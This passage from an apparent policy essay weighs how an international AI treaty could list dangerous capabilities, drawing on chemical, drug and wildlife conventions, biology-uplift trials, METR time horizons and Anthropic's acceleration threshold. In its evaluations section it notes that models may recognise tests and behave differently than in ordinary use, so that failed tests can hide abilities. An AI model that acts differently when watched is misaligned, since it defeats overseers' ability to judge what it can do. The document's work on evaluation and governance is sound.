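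The figures that Faisal reports from Kaplan's article support this. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Each company also measures loss on its own text and in its own units, which would be another problem for a treaty.

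Loss has a similar weakness to log Kow, which made TBPH look more likely to accumulate than the feeding experiments did. But loss can make the more dangerous error of understating a model's capabilities, because later training can make a model much more capable while its loss hardly changes.

Compute is still useful as a trigger for testing. If developers only had to test models that exceeded 10^25 operations and report the results, including some harmless models would do little damage. Governments could then set the threshold low and use other evidence to determine whether a model has a dangerous capability.

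### Benchmarks and evaluations

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure ability more directly, but they become less useful as models approach the limit of what they can measure. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. An article on the Chinese site 53AI reports that models succeeded at about 20% of its tasks in 2024 and had nearly mastered it 15 months later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

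A treaty that named one benchmark and a passing score would therefore soon cover nearly every new model. The Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers offer a partial solution by placing models and many benchmarks on a common scale, which lets testers add harder benchmarks without starting again.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always means the same amount of extra heat. On a general capability scale, a rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. Uneven units matter less for a cutoff, which only requires that higher-scoring models are generally more capable. The larger problem for a list is that a committee can't tell from a general score whether a model can help with a particular weapon.

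Evaluations designed around a specific danger can test whether a model increases it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps.

The result of a capability test depends on how well the tester draws out the model's abilities. More attempts, better tools or additional training may reveal an ability that a hurried test missed. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently than they would in ordinary use, a problem that does not arise when measuring how fast a chemical degrades.

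Success in an evaluation is therefore much better evidence than failure. A model that completes a dangerous task under realistic conditions has the ability, but a model that fails may only have an ability the testers didn't find. An AI agreement should let a committee rely on one well-documented success, but require much more evidence before the committee clears a model. At a minimum, testers would need access to a version without safeguards, permission to train it further, and enough time to build suitable tools.

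Judging the results can also become harder as models improve. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the safeguards Anthropic chose for that model, but thought its process for such decisions was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next generation. A committee using the same evaluations would face these difficulties too, though its members would have less of a stake in the model's release.

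### Help with biological weapons

The largest trial of this kind gave weaker results than many experts expected. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks on tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. About half could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The others had only the internet.

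Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The people with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, and they had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

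The trial was too small to exclude a worrying effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial with the same baseline success rate would need roughly 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It would also have to be quick, since OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the eight weeks of this one.

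The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released it in 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with such weapons, according to the company's *System card* (2025). The trial makes a dramatic effect on novices much less likely for models of that generation, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's caution was mistaken, because an effect of 2.6 times would matter a great deal. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst case. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but many struggled to get accurate answers from the models, and more practised users might have done better.

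By 2026 Anthropic had gone further. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and its September card for Claude Opus 5.5 also treats that model as reaching CB-1. These decisions don't contradict the trial. The models were released a year or more apart, and the trial estimated an average effect, while Anthropic had to choose safeguards with incomplete evidence.

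A committee with both pieces of evidence should probably list the capability, because the potential harm is enormous and a leading developer already treats its own models as able to contribute to it. The committee could then add Opus 5.5 to the register, unless further testing showed that the model gave only minor help. The trial alone would give the committee less reason to add the models from mid-2025.

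The Convention's rule on scientific uncertainty would help here, but its requirement that harm be "likely" would suit AI poorly. That requirement works for a pollutant that reaches many people in small amounts. A biological attack in any given year is unlikely, even if AI makes one easier. In an invented example, a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people from 1 in 1,000 to 1.4 in 1,000. The attack is still very unlikely, but the expected number of deaths rises by 400 a year. The test in an AI agreement should therefore be whether a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm. Under the Convention's wording, a member could correctly object that a catastrophe was not likely and keep the capability off the list.

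### Thresholds met on expectation

Some dangers may develop too quickly for a committee to wait until it can observe them. Anthropic's policy allows for this in its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company meets the threshold if it observes that AI has helped double the pace of progress, or expects that it will, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the earlier rate. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, the Mythos 5.2 system card had stated that the model itself did not seem to have met it.

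The announcement followed a close dispute over whether Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic reported in August that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated from its figures that the acceleration was 1.97 times. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed it by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, and Lewis's point about units applies strongly here, because saying that progress has doubled assumes that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of progress.

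Waiting for a clear measurement would also have a drawback, because the results of faster research appear only after the research has taken place. By November, Anthropic had acknowledged in its filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. Better early indicators would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

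Annex D already allows some use of predictions. A nominating party can base its case for long-range transport on a model of how the chemical behaves, and should, where possible, compare toxicity with "detected or predicted levels". Scientists can check such a prediction by sampling Arctic air, but a forecast of AI progress is harder for outsiders to test, especially when the developer won't publish the evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could accelerate other developers. Anthropic would presumably be even less willing to share it with a committee of experts from 31 governments.

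A treaty could accept forecasts under stricter conditions than Anthropic sets for itself. The developer or government making a forecast should have to specify what it expects to happen and by when. Independent evaluators should see the evidence, even if the public can't. The finding could lapse after a set period, such as a year, unless new evidence supported it. It should also lead first to measures that are easy to reverse if the forecast is wrong, such as tighter security and more monitoring. Anthropic's own plan relies largely on such measures, including detailed records of critical AI development work.

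A developer should not be the only one who can make the finding. Anthropic chose to announce that it expected to cross its threshold, but another company could avoid new duties by forecasting slower progress. In its policy, Anthropic also separates what it will do alone from more demanding measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. An agreement could apply those measures to its competitors too, but only if someone other than the developer could decide when the threshold had been met.

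### Can criteria work if a model's abilities change?

A critic could accept all of this and still object that AI models change in ways chemicals don't. A half-life varies with temperature and other conditions, but the molecule remains the same. A model's abilities can grow after its release as people give it better tools, find better ways to use it or train it further. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology tools that make fewer errors than the models they tested. Even a careful assessment by a committee could be out of date a few months later.

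The Convention already covers some substances because of what they turn into. The PFOA listing, for example, includes compounds that degrade to PFOA. An AI agreement could similarly classify a model by what it can do after modest further work. Testers would give the model the best tools available and train it further, up to a fixed limit, perhaps 1% of its original training compute (an invented figure). If it then had a listed capability, the agreement would treat the original model as having that capability too.

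The limit would need to be more generous for open-weight models, because anyone can modify them and their developers can't withdraw them. The developer of a hosted model controls most changes to it and could retest it after each major one. A separate product that combined the model with new tools would need its own test.

This answers the objection better when the committee finds a dangerous capability than when it finds none. An open-weight model that can help make a weapon today will still be able to do so next year, because people can keep using the same copy. A finding that a model is safe can become outdated, so it should expire when testers develop much better tools or methods.

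Even then, predicting what a model can become is harder than predicting how a chemical breaks down. Chemistry limits the products a molecule can form, and scientists can often identify the important ones. Nobody knows in advance every tool that users will attach to a model or how much each tool will add to its capabilities. Testing with a safety margin reduces the chance of missing a dangerous combination, but an open-weight model that passed every test could still become dangerous after millions of people had downloaded it.

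## Setting deadlines, voting rules and opt-outs for an AI list

Good criteria would help an AI agreement little if governments took as long to add each entry as they do under the Stockholm Convention. The median time from screening a chemical to binding law is almost five years, and the Committee's review alone took 32 months for the three chemicals listed in 2025.

### How many models appear during one review

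Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 about 12 weeks later and Fable 5.2 about 10 weeks after that. If the company kept up that average of 11 weeks, it would release 12 more versions during a 32-month review and 23 before the listing bound anyone. Version numbers are a crude measure because a developer can give a new number to a small improvement. It helps to look at what the models can do as well.

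METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. About eight months later, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, a sevenfold increase, or a doubling roughly every three months. METR's original estimate, covering 2019 to early 2025, was a doubling every seven months.

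Even at the older, slower rate, the time horizon would grow about 24-fold during a 32-month review. At the faster rate it would grow more than a thousandfold, but nobody should take that figure literally, because it comes from only two models and the second was already near the limit of METR's tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

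The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

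A more basic doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a good reason not to write a time horizon into a treaty. But the Convention's timetable would still be too slow, because even if the true horizon doubled only once a year, it would grow more than sixfold during the review.

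The pace may also be increasing. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

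### How much time a committee would have

A rule against publishing a dangerous model's weights has to take effect before somebody publishes an equally capable model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

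The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, performs at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for previous models. Models can improve a lot in that time. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

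A committee would therefore have about three to seven months from the release of a closed model with a dangerous ability. The Convention's median is about 19 times as long as the three-month gap. Raschka notes that companies may reach these scores earlier with private models, so the committee would have longer if developers had to report abilities before release.

Testing doesn't have to take all of that time. METR needs at least one to two weeks and about 1,000 runs to estimate a time horizon. But it has limited capacity, and in May 2026 it had no estimate for three recent models, including GPT-5.5. Its study of acceleration at Anthropic took 11 weeks, about as long as the company takes to release a new version. A treaty body would need enough staff to test several models at once.

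### Faster procedures in other treaties

Governments have already agreed to faster procedures in other fields, and each one required them to give up something different.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the limits on gases it already controls through a procedure called adjustment. Parties receive a proposal at least six months before they meet. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, if they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party six months after official notice, with no opt-out. In September 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, by about ten years, and the change was in force by May 2008.

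Under the Montreal Protocol, governments gave up the right to refuse faster cuts, but only for gases they had already agreed to control. Adding a new gas requires an amendment that each country must ratify. The parties added another family of refrigerants, HFCs, in October 2016, and the amendment took effect in January 2019, but China and India did not join it until 2021 and the United States until 2022. An AI agreement could copy this division by letting its members lower an existing compute threshold by vote, while each government decided whether to accept a new kind of control. The drawback is that controls on new capabilities, which are the main reason for having a list, would have to wait for each government to accept them.

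The Chemical Weapons Convention can add new items quickly. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents. The group was missing from the treaty's schedules, which list chemicals subject to declaration and inspection. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these agents. The Executive Council, a standing body of 41 states, had 90 days to make a recommendation and recommended approval on the last day, 14 January 2019.

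If no party had objected within the next 90 days, the change would have passed automatically. Russia objected and made a proposal of its own, so the matter went to the conference of all parties. The conference can decide by a two-thirds vote, but on 27 November 2019 it adopted both proposals by consensus. They took effect for every party on 7 June 2020, less than 20 months after the first proposal. Without the objection, the process could have taken about a year.

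The speed comes from the fixed deadlines and from treating silence as consent. Governments can't block a change by ignoring it, and they can't opt out afterwards. They gave up fairly little by agreeing to this, because the treaty already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was on a schedule, and Novichoks have no commercial market. Leading AI models earn billions of dollars, so governments would fight harder over listing them.

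The UN drug conventions go further in letting some states make decisions that bind others. Under the 1961 convention on narcotic drugs, the World Health Organization recommends a change, and the 53 states on the Commission on Narcotic Drugs accept or reject it by simple majority. The decision binds each party when that party receives the notice. A party can ask the UN's Economic and Social Council for a review within 90 days, but the decision applies in the meantime. In December 2020 the Commission voted by 27 to 25, with one abstention, to remove cannabis from the treaty's strictest category. Most of the treaty's more than 180 parties had no vote.

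That convention also lets the Commission impose controls provisionally before the World Health Organization has finished its assessment. The 1971 convention on psychotropic substances, which covers drugs such as LSD and amphetamines, has a more cautious procedure. A listing needs the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members and takes effect after 180 days. During that time, a party in exceptional circumstances can decline the full controls, but it must still apply a minimum set, including licences for manufacturers and traders.

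CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, can act quickly because governments can opt out of its listings. A species is listed if two-thirds of the parties voting agree, and the listing takes effect 90 days after the meeting. Within those 90 days, any party can enter a reservation, and it is then treated as a non-party for trade in that species. Governments therefore give up very little by accepting decisions by vote. However, the full conference meets only about every three years, so a proposal can wait much longer for a vote than the 90 days a listing takes to become binding.

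In October 1989 the CITES parties voted 76 to 11 to ban international trade in African elephant ivory, and the ban took effect in January 1990. Botswana, South Africa and Zimbabwe were among the countries that entered reservations, but Japan, the largest buyer, did not. The countries that opted out could still sell ivory without breaking the treaty, but they had hardly any buyers.

### Provisional listing and default outcomes

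A procedure for AI could combine the Chemical Weapons Convention's deadlines with the 1961 drug convention's provisional controls. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Deadline | Step | If there is no decision by then |
|---|---|---|
| Day 14 | Expert committee checks the nomination and can list the capability provisionally by simple majority | No provisional listing, but the review continues |
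| Day 75 | Committee finishes testing and votes on a recommendation by two-thirds | Any provisional listing ends, and members publish their reasons |
| Day 105 | Governments can object to a recommendation | The recommendation becomes binding |
| Day 135 | If a government has objected, a council of states can reject the recommendation by simple majority | The recommendation becomes binding for one year |

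The final decision would come after 105 or 135 days, which is fast enough for the gap in cybersecurity but not for the three-month gap on general benchmarks. This makes the provisional listing important. The provisional listing should require only steps that are easy to undo, such as keeping the weights private, tightening security and reporting incidents. A mistaken provisional listing would delay the publication of a developer's weights by about two months. Without the power to list provisionally, the committee could not stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model that belonged on the list during the review, and nobody could recall them afterward.

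Two months is still a long time in a market where a leading model may have a successor within three. A government could nominate capabilities just to hold up a foreign competitor. Listing a capability instead of a named model reduces the temptation, because the nominating government's own developers would face the same restrictions if their models had that capability. The committee could also refuse a second provisional listing for the same capability without new evidence.

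What happens when a committee doesn't decide matters as much as the deadlines. The Stockholm committee could postpone its decision on the brominated dioxins without voting. In the example, the committee would have to vote by day 75. A minority of more than a third could still defeat the proposal, but only by voting against it in public. After a positive recommendation, further delay would favour listing.

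Governments may reasonably dislike a default in favor of listing, because it moves power to whoever controls two-thirds of the committee. They would probably fight over the committee's membership. A default against listing would be easier to negotiate, but it would let any government block a listing by prolonging the discussion. As a compromise, a listing that passed over an objection would end after one year unless the council renewed it. Governments might also agree to defaults only for restrictions on publishing weights and insist on a positive vote for anything that took a hosted model off the market.

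### Who does the work and with what information

A committee that meets for one week a year can't keep to this calendar. An AI committee would need full-time members and its own testers, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention has a standing council and a permanent technical staff. Full-time members would also have less reason to defer to the ministries they came from, especially if they could serve only one term.

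The testers would need access to developers' models and internal results. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report suggest that full access could be hard to get. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention handle commercial secrets under confidentiality rules, and an AI agreement could similarly let testers see the evidence but publish only their conclusions. If a developer refused access, the committee could presume that its model had the nominated capability until the developer showed otherwise. This would be harsh on a developer whose government forbade the disclosure, but without a rule like this, refusing would be the easiest way to avoid a listing.

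Exemptions should be short. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that wanted to keep using the pesticide methyl bromide for critical uses after 2005 generally had to justify the amounts again each year. The United States' exemption fell from about 9,500 tonnes for 2005 to about 235 tonnes for 2016. Better alternatives explain part of the fall, but growers also had to say in each annual request whether they had tried them. An AI exemption might allow hospitals or security researchers to use a model with a listed capability through supervised accounts. Six months would be a sensible limit, because by then the model would probably have been replaced and the exemption would need review.

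Governments should not be the only ones able to make nominations. The World Health Organization can start a review under the drug conventions, and the EU's scientific panel can send an alert about an AI model. In an AI agreement, the committee should be able to open a case itself, since a government may hesitate to draw attention to an ability developed by its own leading company. Outside researchers and developers could submit evidence, but the committee should decide whether to act on it. Otherwise, it could spend its two weeks sorting through competitors' complaints.

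### What happens when one state opts out

Suppose three states, A, B and C, agree to list a capability and forbid their developers to publish the weights of any model that has it. C has a large developer, and A and B have smaller ones. Without the rule, there is a 60% chance that C's developer publishes such a model within a year, and a 20% chance for each of the other two. The three decisions are independent. For comparison, suppose the states also make a persistent chemical, and that C releases 60 tonnes of it a year and A and B release 20 tonnes each. The numbers are invented.

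| States bound by the listing | Chemical released in a year | Chance that at least one developer publishes a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 tonnes | 74% |
| A and B | 60 tonnes | 60% |
| C only | 40 tonnes | 36% |
| All three | 0 tonnes | 0% |

If C opts out, the chemical listing still prevents 40% of the pollution, but the AI listing lowers the chance of publication by only about a fifth, from 74% to 60%. This is because each tonne of the chemical does additional harm, whereas a single published model is enough to give the ability to people everywhere, including in A and B. C's participation alone would lower the chance of publication more than that of A and B together.

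A temporary opt-out would also be harder to undo for AI than for chemicals. While the EU stayed out of the HBCDD listing, European releases added to the pollution, but they could fall once it accepted the listing. If C stayed out of the AI listing for two years, there would be an 84% chance that its developer published a dangerous model, and joining in the third year would not remove the copies.

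Trade restrictions like the Stockholm Convention's would also help less, because a published model doesn't pass through customs and people in A and B can download it without paying C's developer.

The example exaggerates the problem for hosted models. A and B could keep C's hosted model out of their markets, and if the developer earned most of its revenue there, C might decide that opting out was not worth the loss. The countries that stayed out of the ivory ban were in roughly that position. But a hosted agent in C could still attack computers in A and B, so lost sales would reduce the danger only if they changed what C's government or the developer chose to do.

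### When opt-outs are worth having

The best argument for opt-outs is that some governments might not join without them. A government that can refuse a particular listing risks less by signing and has less reason to block the listing for everyone else. India objected to listing pentachlorophenol under the Stockholm Convention, but the listing passed because Stockholm allows a vote when consensus fails. The same objection would have blocked a listing under the Rotterdam Convention, which requires consensus.

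Whether this is a good trade depends on which listings C would reject. Suppose the agreement will make five listings and C, if allowed to opt out, would accept four. If all five cover equal amounts of risk, opt-outs secure 80% of the benefit in C. A strict agreement secures all of it if C joins and none if C doesn't. The strict agreement is therefore better only if C is more than 80% likely to join it. But C will probably reject the listing that costs its developer most, which may also be the most important one. If that listing covers 60% of the risk, opt-outs secure only 40% of the benefit, and the strict agreement is better if C is more than 40% likely to join.

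Almost every country has joined the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, even though both have strict rules. But the Protocol offered developing countries money and more time, restricted trade with non-members, and covered chemicals for which industry was finding substitutes. A state that hosts a leading AI company might have no substitute for what it gave up. It would be more likely to accept a strict rule if its main competitor accepted the same rule on the same day and inspectors could check that both complied.

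Opt-outs therefore make most sense for capabilities whose harm stays mostly within the state that refuses, or grows gradually with the number of users. They also do little harm when that state has no developer close to the limit. They are hardest to defend for capabilities where one published model would defeat the listing. For those, an agreement could borrow the partial opt-out of the 1971 drug convention. A state could refuse the full controls, for example by letting its companies sell a hosted model more widely, but it would still have to keep the weights secure and unpublished. Each opt-out could expire after six months unless the government renewed it and gave reasons.

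Another option is to delay a listing until the states that host most of the leading developers have accepted it. That would protect A and B from restricting their own companies while C gained their customers, but it would also in effect give C a veto. The Montreal Protocol's double majority would have the same problem in AI because so few countries lead the field. If the group with leading developers included only the United States and China, a majority of the group would require both.

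A voting rule also cannot stop a state from leaving the agreement. A party can withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. If an AI agreement had the same clause, a government could leave in little more time than passed between Anthropic's last two releases. A longer notice period, perhaps a year, would at least keep the restrictions in force while other states tried to persuade the government to stay.
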